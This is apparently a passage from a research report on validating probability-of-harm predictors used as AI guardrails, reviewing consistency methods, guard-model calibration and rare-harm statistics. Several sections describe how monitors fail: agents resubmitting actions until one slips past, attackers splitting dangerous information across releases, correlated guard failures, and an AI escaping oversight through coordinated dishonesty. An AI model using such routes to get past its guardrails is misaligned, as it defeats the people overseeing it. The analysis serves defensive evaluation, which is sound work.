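Training a model to be calibrated requires known outcomes, but developers can generate any number of consistency checks without waiting for outcomes, so they may be tempted to train on those too. Many different sets of answers are perfectly consistent, so whether this training brings a model closer to the truth depends on what else the training objective contains. Training on a check also makes that check less informative as a test.

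### Removing arbitrage from forecasts

Paleka and colleagues tried a simple version that adjusts a model's answers without changing its weights. Their ArbitrageForecaster takes a question, generates related questions, and gets a base model's forecast for each. It then replaces these forecasts with the consistent set that a trader would choose to profit from their inconsistencies, and returns the new forecast for the original question. For two wordings of one question, this means averaging the log-odds, so forecasts of 40% and 70% become about 55.5%.

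Forecasts can still be inconsistent after one adjustment. Suppose the base model gives a question 50%, a rewording 60%, and a rewording of the rewording 70%. The adjusted forecasts are about 55% for the question and 65% for the first rewording, so they still differ. Paleka and colleagues therefore repeated the adjustment for up to four rounds. They prove that if the forecasts settle at values strictly between 0 and 1, violations of the rule shrink to zero. The proof doesn't assume that the base model is accurate, so it also applies to a model that forecasts badly.

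Using all ten checks for four rounds would have cost about $2,500 per question, so the experiment used only a few of them. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini on questions from news articles after four rounds. Violations are measured with the arbitrage metric, and lower is better in every column.

| Rule used for the adjustment | Negation violation | Cond violation | Average over ten checks | Brier score |
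|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and Paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Adjusting for negation reduced negation violations by a factor of nine, but overall consistency and accuracy both got worse. Of the nine other checks, the five that include a question about whether several things are all true (And, AndOr, But, Cond and CondCond) got worse, while the other four (Paraphrase, Consequence, Or and ExpEvidence) improved.

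This may be because GPT-4o-mini handles the negations of such questions badly. Suppose it gives A a probability of 15%, "A and B" 10%, and "A and B will not both happen" 60%. The last answer implies 40% for "A and B", so the adjustment raises that forecast from 10% to about 21%. This is higher than the forecast for A alone, although "A and B" can't be more likely than A.

The worse Brier score doesn't contradict the theorem that a suitable repair improves an incoherent set of forecasts as a whole, because ArbitrageForecaster returns only the forecast for the original question. That forecast can get worse if the model forecasts negated questions less accurately.

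Adjusting for Paraphrase or ExpEvidence improved the Brier score slightly. Four rounds of the Paraphrase adjustment amount to a weighted average over five wordings, and averaging often improves forecasts anyway, so this gain is weak evidence that consistency itself helps. Paleka and colleagues conclude that adjustment did not reliably improve accuracy or results on the checks it left out.

They warn that a model trained on these metrics could learn to score well without becoming more accurate. For example, a forecaster who answered 50% to every question would pass seven of the ten checks, failing only But, Cond and CondCond.

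### Searching activations for a consistent feature

In an earlier paper, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for consistency in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, instead of in its answers. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), aims to determine from the activations whether a statement is true. It uses no labels and does not change the model.

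For each yes-or-no question $q_i$, CCS creates one text that ends in "yes", $x_i^+$, and one that ends in "no", $x_i^-$. It subtracts the average activations of each group, so that a classifier cannot simply detect the last word. It then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to turn the activations for a text into a probability p that the text is true. The probe minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big).$$

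The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from answering 50% to everything. Across ten datasets, CCS did better than asking the models directly, which suggested that truth might be one of the few features with this structure.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features have it too. Let h be any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, and consider a probe with

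$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i).$$

Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question:

$$\big[h(q_i) - (1 - (1 - h(q_i)))\big]^2 = 0, \qquad \min\{h(q_i),\,1-h(q_i)\}^2 = 0 .$$

Here h does not have to be the truth. It could be whether a character in the prompt agrees with the statement, or the result of a coin toss. For n questions, $2^n$ labellings have zero loss, and only one is correct. Reversing every label also leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS does not determine which of its two labels means "true".

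A real probe can only find features that the activations encode in a simple form, so it cannot find most of these labellings. But it can still find features other than truth. In experiments, Farquhar and colleagues found that the probes detected whichever feature was most prominent, which was sometimes a character's opinion. They expect later unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty, for example in distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is simulating knows.

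### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, got much better results by adding a requirement that depends on the model's existing knowledge. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels D that maximises

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples}) - I(D) .$$

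The sum measures how well a pretrained language model can predict each label $y_i$ after seeing the others in its prompt. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as marking two different answers to a maths problem as correct. α sets the balance between the two terms.

The search starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, fixing contradictions. It keeps any change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it, so that it doesn't get stuck. The developers then fine-tune the model on the labels. The table compares this model's accuracy with that of CCS and of models fine-tuned on correct labels or on labels from human annotators.

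| Task | ICM | Correct labels | Human annotators | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | – | – |

People identified the male author only 60% of the time, so on that task the method brought out an ability that human labels would probably have missed. Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model trained without human labels. On average, the assistant matched a version trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. Another Anthropic reward model scored both assistants, so this result depends on how reliable its scores are.

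The extra information comes from pretraining, as an example from the paper shows. One pair of claims is that honesty is more harmless than lying and that lying is more harmless than honesty. Another pair compares writing correct code with cheating on the tests. Logically, exactly one claim in each pair must be true, so a labelling that favours lying and cheating is as consistent as one that favours honesty and correct code. The pretrained model assigns a higher probability to the labelling that favours honesty and correct code because of what it already learned from human text, and consistency helps to extract this knowledge.

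ICM fails when the model has no such knowledge. Wen and colleagues built a dataset in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and asked the model only which poem was better. It did no better than chance. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search can also give every example the same label, as it did almost every time on the Alpaca task.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as its joint log-probability under a prior. They prove that penalising incoherent answers gives the best lower bound on worst-case accuracy when the prior is as close as possible to the process that generates correct answers. A pretrained model is usually the best prior available. They note that the method with the best lower bound is not necessarily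 the most accurate in practice.

In their experiments, a small Llama model answered 100 maths problems repeatedly, with its other answers in the prompt. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but finding that round requires the correct answers. In early trials, the model sometimes settled on answers that fitted together well but were poor. Generating half of the answers from the original prompt alone made this less common.

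Even with a perfect prior, the most coherent set of answers is a poor substitute for a probability of harm. For the 3 a.m. request to run the backup script, the most probable combination, at 83%, is an ordinary account and no data loss. A method that picks the most coherent combination would label the script harmless and leave out the 8.6% chance that it is harmful, which a guardrail needs. Qiu and colleagues describe a sampling version that can preserve such probabilities, but it loses them as it concentrates on the most coherent answers.

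### Stress tests of unsupervised methods

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual benchmarks are too easy. They tested CCS and related probes. Instead of ICM itself, they tested a substitute that needs less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its previous labels.

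Prominent irrelevant features again caused errors. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen one of two maths solutions, most methods' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points. Changing the tense of a solution made little difference, probably because tense is less prominent to the model. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, almost every method's labels matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts.

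The test closest to a guardrail's job used sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. In practice, nearly all the commands a developer could collect would be safe, so the researchers used training sets that were 99% or 100% safe. They measured how often a method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, where guessing would give 50%. No method trained on these sets exceeded 75%. A probe trained instead on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

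The methods were also overconfident. On a mixture of maths solutions and political value judgments, they gave the value judgments scores about as extreme as those for the maths, although the value judgments had no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues warn that without reliable labels, failures like these can go unnoticed until something goes badly wrong.

### Losses that have the posterior as their minimum

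Many wrong answers can satisfy the objectives of the methods above, but LawZero requires an objective that only the Bayesian posterior minimises. Research on amortised inference provides examples. In amortised inference, a network is trained in advance to approximate the results of Bayesian calculations so that it can answer later questions quickly.

One example is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which Emmanuel Bengio, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step, such as a causal graph one arrow at a time. It is trained to produce each object x with probability proportional to a score R(x). In Bayesian inference, x is a possible explanation of the data, and R(x) is the prior probability of x times the probability of the data given x. This product is often easy to calculate for one explanation but hard to sum over all of them.

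Suppose there is only one way to build each object. Let q(x) be the probability that the network produces x, and let Z be the network's learned estimate of the total score. A common loss is

$$\ell(x) = \big(\log Z + \log q(x) - \log R(x)\big)^2 .$$

If the loss is zero for every x, then Z q(x) = R(x) for every x. The probabilities q(x) add up to 1, so summing both sides gives $Z = \sum_x R(x)$. It follows that

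$$q(x) = \frac{R(x)}{\sum_{x'} R(x')},$$

which is exactly the posterior. When there are several ways to build an object, the loss has an extra term, but the conclusion is the same.

A small loss on every object is nearly as good. If the quantity inside the square never exceeds ε in absolute value, every probability is within a factor of $e^{2\varepsilon}$ of the posterior. For ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.22, even for very rare explanations.

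A small average loss on sampled objects does not guarantee this. The 3 a.m. request could come from an ordinary account or a hijacked one. These explanations have scores of 0.99 × 0.03 = 0.0297 and 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006, so the posterior probability of hijacking is 16.8%. Suppose a network gives hijacking a probability of only 0.01% and has learned Z = 0.0297.

| Explanation | Posterior | Network's probability | Loss |
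|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | 83.2% | 99.99% | 0.00000001 |
| Hijacked account | 16.8% | 0.01% | 58 |

If the developers draw training examples from the network itself, the hijacked account comes up once in 10,000 draws and the average loss is about 0.006. A batch of 1,000 draws has a 90% chance of not including it, and the measured loss is then practically zero. Yet the network's implied probability of data loss is 0.2% instead of 8.6%.

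Drawing examples from another source can solve this problem, since a single training example with a hijacked account would reveal the enormous loss. But something has to propose that example, and in Scientist AI the Explainer does this during training. Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to consider whether a claim is true whenever a query involves someone making that claim. This would help if a security report in the dataset said that intruders had hijacked accounts, but it gives less protection against a cause of harm that nobody has written about.

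An objective with a single minimum cannot have the $2^n$ solutions of CCS. Bengio and colleagues also require that if a sequence of Predictors brings their objective J towards zero, the sequence must approach the posterior on every query. But they give only requirements like these and no formula for J, so nobody can calculate how large an error a given value of J would allow. A training run that estimated J from sampled queries could also miss errors, as in the GFlowNet example.

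### Designing checks that training has not used

Tests of a trained Predictor are informative only if they use checks that differ from the training signal. The forecaster adjusted for negation would do very well on new negation questions, but its violations on the Cond check doubled. Checks with different names are not always independent, however. Results on Paraphrase improved along with those on Negation, probably because both adjustments average over different phrasings of nearly the same question.

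Potash tested ordinary language models by comparing their direct answers with averaged ones. LawZero's objective penalises inconsistencies among latent statements, so training may target this comparison. A small discrepancy would then be weaker evidence of coherence in a Predictor than in a model that had never trained on the comparison. The tester could hold back other types of constraint, such as Bayes' rule over several pieces of evidence or conjunctions of three events.

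Developers should also leave some subject areas out of the consistency training. If they train on questions about politics and economics, the tester can use questions about computer security. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing paraphrase, translation, contradiction and entailment, including in areas where the training data contain mostly claims and few established facts. They also suggest pairs that differ only in whether they state a fact or report a claim, such as "the script keeps a copy of every file" and "the vendor says that the script keeps a copy of every file". If a Predictor's probability for the first statement stayed high despite strong evidence that the vendor was wrong, that would show it had learned to track what vendors say.

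If the same language model writes the negations for both training and testing, the Predictor can learn to recognise that model's phrasing and be consistent only when it appears. Similarly, some checks need a second, randomly chosen question, and Paleka and colleagues say it would be cheating to let the forecaster use the same choice as the test. A tester could use a different language model, questions written by people, and a search for questions that produce the largest contradictions. Paleka and colleagues propose using such a search in training, in which case the tester would need a separate one.

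A consistency check loses value if developers use it to choose between models, even if it never enters the training objective. Suppose 20 versions of a Predictor all have a true failure rate of 5%, and each answers 500 pairs of questions. The best version will typically fail only about 16 pairs, or 3.2%, by luck. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to choose between versions using measures that depend only on the fixed dataset, which could include consistency checks. Developers should therefore not see the final set of questions until they have chosen a version.

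Finally, some of the held-out questions should have answers that the tester can calculate, like the textile plant and protein puzzles. Consistency checks alone would not have shown that GPT-4o-mini became less accurate when Paleka and colleagues adjusted it for both negation and paraphrase. Its average consistency violation barely changed, from 0.030 to 0.031, while its Brier score rose from 0.185 to 0.202.

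## Estimating rare harms from actions chosen to look safe

Puzzles with computable answers can reveal errors in simple inference, but the harm from a real action depends on facts that no puzzle contains. Testers eventually need to compare the AI's estimates with real outcomes. This is difficult because the harms a guardrail is meant to prevent are rare, and because the actions aren't a random sample. People and AI agents seeking approval may submit whichever version of an action has the lowest estimated risk.

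### Sample sizes for rare harms

Suppose a company runs n scripts that the Predictor rated as very safe, and none of them destroys data. If the true rate of data loss were p, the chance of seeing no losses would be $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$. This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs 30,000 scripts without a loss, and to show that it is below 1 in a million, three million. A single loss among the 30,000 would raise the upper limit to about 1 in 6,300.

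Detecting a large underestimate takes fewer outcomes. Suppose the Predictor estimates a 0.1% chance of loss for each of 500 scripts. Three or more losses would occur only about 1% of the time if the estimate is right, but 88% of the time if the true rate is 1%. But if the estimate is 1 in a million, detecting a tenfold underestimate with the same reliability takes about 500,000 outcomes.

The Predictor could answer three million questions fairly easily, but someone also has to find out what happened in each case. The cases have to be independent too. If 30,000 scripts run on ten servers, they provide only about ten trials of whether the servers have a hidden flaw.

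Nobody can run trials in which a failure would kill thousands of people, and there are few past cases to count. So an estimate of the probability of such an event has to be based on a model of how it could happen.

### Limits from software reliability

Aviation engineers have faced the same problem. Flight-control software may need a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, which implies about ten billion hours between failures. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated that a tester who ran one copy until it failed would wait 1.14 million years on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

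Repairing faults during testing doesn't help enough. In one program, the failure rate per input was 98% after the first repair and below 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aviation target, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian reasoning. Suppose someone with no prior opinion of a program watches it run for $t_0$ hours without a failure. Their probability that it will run for another t hours without one should be

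$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t} .$$

The program therefore has only an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. By the same reasoning, after 30,000 harmless releases, there is an even chance that at least one of the next 30,000 will cause harm.

A strong prior belief in the program could make up the difference, but that belief needs its own evidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n+1)/(n+2), again starting from no prior opinion. After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1/12, or about 8%.

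Another idea is to combine several monitors. Suppose three programs vote on each answer, and each fails on one input in a million. If their failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, far more failures coincided than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Guard models trained on similar text could likewise all miss the same attack.

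Testing may not reveal this dependence. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably still show no joint failure.

Regulators therefore accept other kinds of evidence. Guidance for civil aircraft software sets no numerical target for software errors and relies on good development practice and documentation. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the aviation standard, which gives no guidance on methods that predict reliability from development data because their results did not justify confidence. The same article reports that IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, recommends probabilistic testing but notes that demonstrating extremely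 high reliability this way is difficult. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends that developers state exactly which properties they claim for a system, since no system is dependable in every respect.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidelines were more cautious and did not let assessors assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, whatever its developers believed. A plant that needed a lower risk had to achieve it with separate safety mechanisms. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, report that the protection system of a proposed British reactor was later required to fail no more than once in a billion demands. They note that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but the results depend on whether the simulation and the program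 that checks the answers are correct.

### Errors in small probabilities

In Potash's study, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct and averaged answers differed by 1.5 percentage points on average. An error of that size changes the odds by about 6% when the probability is 50%, but when the probability is 0.01%, the error is 150 times as large as the probability itself. The model might be much more precise for small probabilities, but the study didn't test this, since it used only questions with answers between 10% and 90%.

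The formulas can also hide differences in this range. To avoid infinite log-odds, Bengio and colleagues replace any probability below a small number ε with ε before taking the logarithm. Suppose ε is 0.1%, and the probability of harm is 0.09% if the system releases an answer and 0.001% if it abstains. Releasing the answer raises the odds of harm ninetyfold, but both figures become 0.1%, so the calculated rise is zero. Designers therefore have to set ε well below the smallest probability that matters.

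Errors in small probabilities barely change the Brier score, but some other measures, such as the log score, remain useful. The log score penalises a forecast by −ln of the probability it gave to what happened. If harm occurs 1% of the time, a forecaster who says 0.1% has an expected log penalty about 25% higher than one who says 1%.

A tester can also add up the estimates for a large group of low-risk actions and compare the total with the number of harms. Suppose 20,000 actions have estimates below 0.1% that add up to 8 expected harms, and 31 harms occur. The estimates were too low by a factor of about four, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.6 to 5.5. The comparison measures the error as a ratio, which a guardrail based on log-odds needs, but it doesn't show which estimates were wrong.

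The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the guardrail allows. A tester can measure it using only harmful examples staged on an isolated system, so the rarity of harm is less of an obstacle. If a guardrail blocks all 300 staged attacks, its miss rate on attacks of that kind is probably below 1%. The result may not hold for a new kind of attack.

### Choosing the lowest estimate

Suppose an agent could carry out a task in 1,000 ways, each with a 10% chance of destroying data. The Predictor's log-odds are right on average, but each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one log-odds unit. About two thirds of the estimates then lie between 4% and 23%.

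If the agent submits the option with the lowest estimate, it also selects the most favourable error. The lowest of 1,000 such errors averages −3.24, which understates the odds of harm by a factor of $e^{3.24}$, or about 25. The chosen option's estimate is about 0.4%, although its true chance of harm is still 10%.

The table shows the typical understatement of the odds for different numbers of equally harmful options and sizes of error.

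| Options | Error of 0.5 log-odds | Error of 1 log-odds | Error of 2 log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2-fold | 5-fold | 22-fold |
| 100 | 3.5-fold | 12-fold | 150-fold |
| 1,000 | 5-fold | 25-fold | 650-fold |
| 1,000,000 | 11-fold | 130-fold | 17,000-fold |

The first two error columns are realistic for current models. The mean errors in Potash's study ranged from 0.34 to 0.73, which would correspond to standard deviations of about 0.4 to 0.9 if the errors were normally distributed.

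A test on randomly chosen actions would miss most of this problem. Suppose the guardrail blocks any action with an estimated risk above 1%. In the example, a random option's estimate falls below 1% only 0.8% of the time, so the guardrail appears to stop more than 99% of the dangerous actions. But among 1,000 options, about eight will have estimates below 1%, and the chance of at least one is above 99.9%. LawZero defines epistemic caution over the queries that the deployed system receives, so a test of it would have to include actions chosen because they look safe.

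The example assumes that all the options are equally dangerous, so choosing among them cannot reduce risk. If their true log-odds also varied with a standard deviation of one, the option with the lowest estimate would typically be about ten times safer than average, measured by odds, but its estimate would still understate its odds of harm about tenfold. A company that chooses the option with the lowest estimate can therefore reduce its risk and still badly underestimate the risk that remains.

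Judged by its own probabilities, the exact posterior would not understate the chance of harm from actions chosen to look safe. If it gives an action a 0.4% chance of harm, choosing the action because of that figure provides no new evidence about harm, so the probability stays at 0.4%. The understatement in the example comes from errors in approximating the posterior, and selection turns a modest compute gap into a large one. A poor prior could cause a similar problem in the data gap.

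Even an agent with no malicious intent might select for underestimates of harm, by revising a plan after each refusal until the guardrail accepts it. The software around the Predictor can also select for them, because Bengio and colleagues allow it to choose the candidate with the lowest predicted harm when several are equally consistent. They require the criteria to be explicit and audited, but choosing the lowest prediction still favours candidates that underestimate harm.

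A tester can measure the effect by running the whole selection process on tasks where the exact probability can be computed, and comparing it with the estimate for the chosen action. Having a second monitor evaluate only the chosen action would also help. If its errors were independent of the first monitor's, its estimate would typically be close to 10%, but Knight and Leveson's experiment gives reason to doubt that the errors would be independent.

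### Calibration of guard models

Guard models are language models that classify users' requests or chatbots' answers as safe or unsafe. Because they are already in use, they provide the most direct evidence on the calibration of automated harm estimates. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on 12 public benchmarks. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error for requests, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for answers, at 11.4%. The models were generally overconfident, and many gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%.

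Calibration varied widely with the data. Llama-Guard's calibration error was 9.0% on one set of requests and 68.1% on another. On requests designed to get around safeguards, WildGuard classified well, with an F1 score (which penalizes both missed harms and false alarms) of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%. Llama-Guard's calibration error also ranged from 10.5% to 49.4% depending on which of ten chatbots wrote the answers.

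In another experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the chatbot's answer with a blank space, which can't be harmful. Llama-Guard3 gave the blank answer an average 62.9% chance of being safe after a harmless request, but only 16.4% after a harmful one, so its estimates depended partly on the request. A Predictor with this weakness could give similar estimates for releasing an answer and for withholding it, so LawZero's guardrail would detect little added risk.

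*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared models on seven benchmarks with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. The table gives results for the five general-purpose models in the main ranking. All were fairly small, with seven to nine billion parameters.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 |
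| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.197 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 |

OLMo had the lowest calibration error but missed the most harm. Llama's calibration error was only 0.030 on harmful items but 0.730 on harmless ones. A newer model, gpt-5.4-mini, missed 19% of harmful items and flagged 10% of harmless ones. A single calibration error figure is therefore a poor measure of how much harm a guardrail would let through.

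Temperature scaling can partly correct overconfidence by dividing a model's log-odds by a constant chosen to fit known outcomes. Hu found that it cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 but left every decision unchanged, so OLMo would still miss 54% of harmful items. Liu and colleagues got much smaller gains when they chose the constant on one benchmark and applied it to others. Llama-Guard's average calibration error on requests fell from 28.5% to 26.3%. Hu's task was easier because each model was fitted and tested on items from the same seven benchmarks.

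Newer guard models have had mixed results on calibration. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, trained a model to compare how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" explain a text, instead of predicting the label directly. Its calibration error was 0.0875, against 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guard models to give consistent verdicts on reworded text. Versions of Llama Guard 3 still had errors of 0.23 to 0.29 with two of the three training methods, but the third reduced the error of Llama Guard models by 35% to 40%.

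A guard model's scores can be less useful when it reasons before giving a verdict. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard that output only a label had a calibration error of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. A reasoning guard gave 99.8% of items a score of almost exactly zero or one, which left little room to adjust the threshold. As a result, it kept only about a tenth of its ability to detect harmful items when false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless ones.

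All these figures also depend on how common harm is in the test data. Lek and colleagues convert their scores to probabilities by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If a text gets a 99% chance of being unsafe on that assumption, but only 1 in 10,000 texts in deployment is unsafe, the same evidence implies a chance of about 1%. A company that knows the base rate can correct for it, but the rate of attacks may change from week to week.

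Guard models judge whether text breaks a safety policy, while the Predictor would estimate whether an action causes harm in the world. Results on guard models therefore don't measure how accurate the Predictor would be, but they do show that a model can perform well on familiar examples and still make large calibration errors on unfamiliar ones. The benchmarks are also too small to test whether an estimate of 0.1% is right. Hu's benchmark has about 1,400 items, half of them harmful.

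### Predictions that change the outcome

Releasing a forecast can change how likely the event is. Suppose a company makes an extra copy of its data whenever an AI announces that the risk of data loss is 10% or more. The true risk is 2% with the copy and 30% without it. If the AI announces 30%, the company makes the copy and the risk falls to 2%. If it announces 2%, the company does nothing and the risk is 30%.

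Bengio and colleagues ask for a released prediction q that remains correct after its own effects:

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\widetilde Q(y \mid x) = q)\big) .$$

Here $\widetilde Q$ is the released prediction, and "do" means that the system sets its value instead of observing it. No number satisfies this condition in the example. There could be a solution if the company became gradually more likely to make the copy as the announced risk rose. For instance, if its chance of making the copy were five times the announced risk, capped at 100%, an announcement of 12.5% would be correct.

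There can also be several solutions. Announcing a 2% chance of a bank run might reassure customers, while announcing a 90% chance might cause the run. The surrounding software then has to choose between them. If there is no solution, it can release the value that comes closest.

Predictions are harder to test against outcomes when they can change what people do. If the Predictor correctly estimates a 30% risk of loss without an extra copy, and the warning leads the company to make one, losses will be far rarer than forecast. The tester has to know which predictions people saw and compare the outcomes with estimates that took this into account.

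When a guardrail blocks a script, nobody learns whether the script would have destroyed data, so a correct refusal looks the same as a false alarm. The record of outcomes therefore covers only actions with a low estimated probability of harm. A company could run some of the blocked scripts on an isolated copy of its server, but this can't reveal harms that depend on people's reactions or on systems the company doesn't control.

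### Many small risks

If a system takes 10,000 actions, each with an independent 0.01% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harm is 63%, even though each action may seem safe enough to allow.

The guardrail's use of log-odds also lets risk accumulate, even if the system records earlier releases, because it compares each release only with abstaining at that point. Suppose it blocks any release that raises the odds of harm tenfold or more, and an attacker needs five pieces of information, each of which raises the odds ninefold. The first raises the probability of harm from 0.001% to 0.009%. If the system's context includes earlier releases, the second starts from that higher baseline, and after five permitted releases the probability is about 37%.

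Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even a guardrail using the exact posterior could let a whole deployment exceed its risk ceiling this way. They treat staying under the ceiling as a separate condition that developers must check or assume. For a deployment of limited length, they suggest dividing a total risk budget among the releases, either by setting a fixed limit for each or by keeping a running total.

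Such a budget would require very precise estimates. If 1,000 releases together are allowed to raise the odds tenfold, and their effects on the log-odds add up, each can contribute only 0.0023 on average. The smallest average gap between direct and averaged answers in Potash's study was 0.08, about 35 times as large.

Random errors could also use up the budget in a running account. Suppose every release is harmless, but the estimated change in log-odds has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the account adds every apparent rise and ignores every apparent fall, it grows by about 0.04 per release on average. The budget runs out after about 58 releases, and the system must then refuse everything until someone resets the budget. Counting falls as well would cancel much of the error, but it would let a release that appears protective offset a dangerous one.

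### The cost of caution in refused actions

A safety margin can compensate for a known error, but it also blocks harmless actions. Suppose a company wants to allow only actions with a probability of harm below 1%. The estimates for its ordinary work are centred on 0.1% and have a standard deviation of 1.5 log-odds units. Each estimate has an error of one log-odds unit.

| Margin | Highest estimate allowed | Ordinary actions refused |
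|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 6% |
| 1.64 log-odds, enough for 95% of individual errors | 0.19% | 33% |
| 3.24 log-odds, the average error of the lowest of 1,000 | 0.04% | 73% |

The larger margin covers only the average selection error, so some dangerous choices would still get through. If people respond to refusals by submitting more versions, the required margin grows. Limiting each task to ten attempts would reduce the average selection error to 1.54, but it would also mean abandoning some legitimate tasks that need more.

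Abstention can be more selective, because the system refuses or sends to a person only the cases where it is least sure. Hu found that it reduced every model's error rate on the remaining items, by an amount that depended on how well the model's confidence identified its mistakes. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained separate models to estimate whether a guardrail's verdict was correct. On unfamiliar datasets, the best calibration error among these models was 0.206, but they ranked verdicts well from most to least reliable. Their estimates can therefore be used to decide which cases a person should review first, but not to estimate how much risk remains in the rest.

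The amount of labor needed for human review depends on scale. A service that sent 1% of ten million daily queries to people would create 100,000 reviews a day. At five minutes each, these would take over 1,000 people working eight-hour days. Reviewing only the least confident verdicts would also miss confident mistakes. These include most of the mistakes caused by choosing actions that look safe, since the chosen action has an unusually low estimated probability of harm.

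Proxy events and near misses provide more data. A proxy for data loss might be a script deleting a file that has no other copy, which counts as a near miss if the company turns out not to need the file. Suppose such deletions happen in 50 of 100,000 runs, and one of them causes actual data loss. The proxy's rate is then fairly well known, at about 1 in 2,000, but the chance that a proxy event leads to data loss is much less certain. One loss in 50 gives a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 11%, so the rate of data loss could be anywhere from 1 in 4 million runs to 1 in 19,000.

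The company could block every script that it expects to trigger the proxy. If one in 50 such events would cause data loss, it would block 49 harmless scripts for every harmful one. An agent selected for avoiding the proxy might also destroy data some other way, such as by corrupting a file instead of deleting it, so the number of near misses could fall without reducing harm.

The British nuclear approach would require fewer refusals for harms that people can reverse or contain. The company could treat every estimate below 1 in 10,000 as 1 in 10,000 when calculating its overall risk, and keep an offline copy of its data that no script can reach. If the scripts that the Predictor rates below 1 in 10,000 caused a loss no more often than that, and the offline copy failed independently in 1 case in 1,000, the risk of permanent loss would be at most 1 in 10 million per script. About 30,000 independent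 trials without a loss could support the 1 in 10,000 limit, whereas testing the combined risk directly would take about 30 million. The company would also have to test the offline copy, which would not protect against harms that nobody can undo, such as the release of dangerous information.

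## Whether a consistent predictor could still understate harm

A Predictor might understate one kind of harm on every related query and still give answers that are consistent with each other. LawZero argues that training is very unlikely to produce such a Predictor. The argument is meant to hold throughout training, including long before the Predictor gets close to the posterior.

### The coordination argument

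Some harms, such as an AI system gradually escaping human oversight, require many wrong safety judgments. LawZero argues that to cause such a harm, the system would have to be dishonest in a coordinated and sustained way across many answers.

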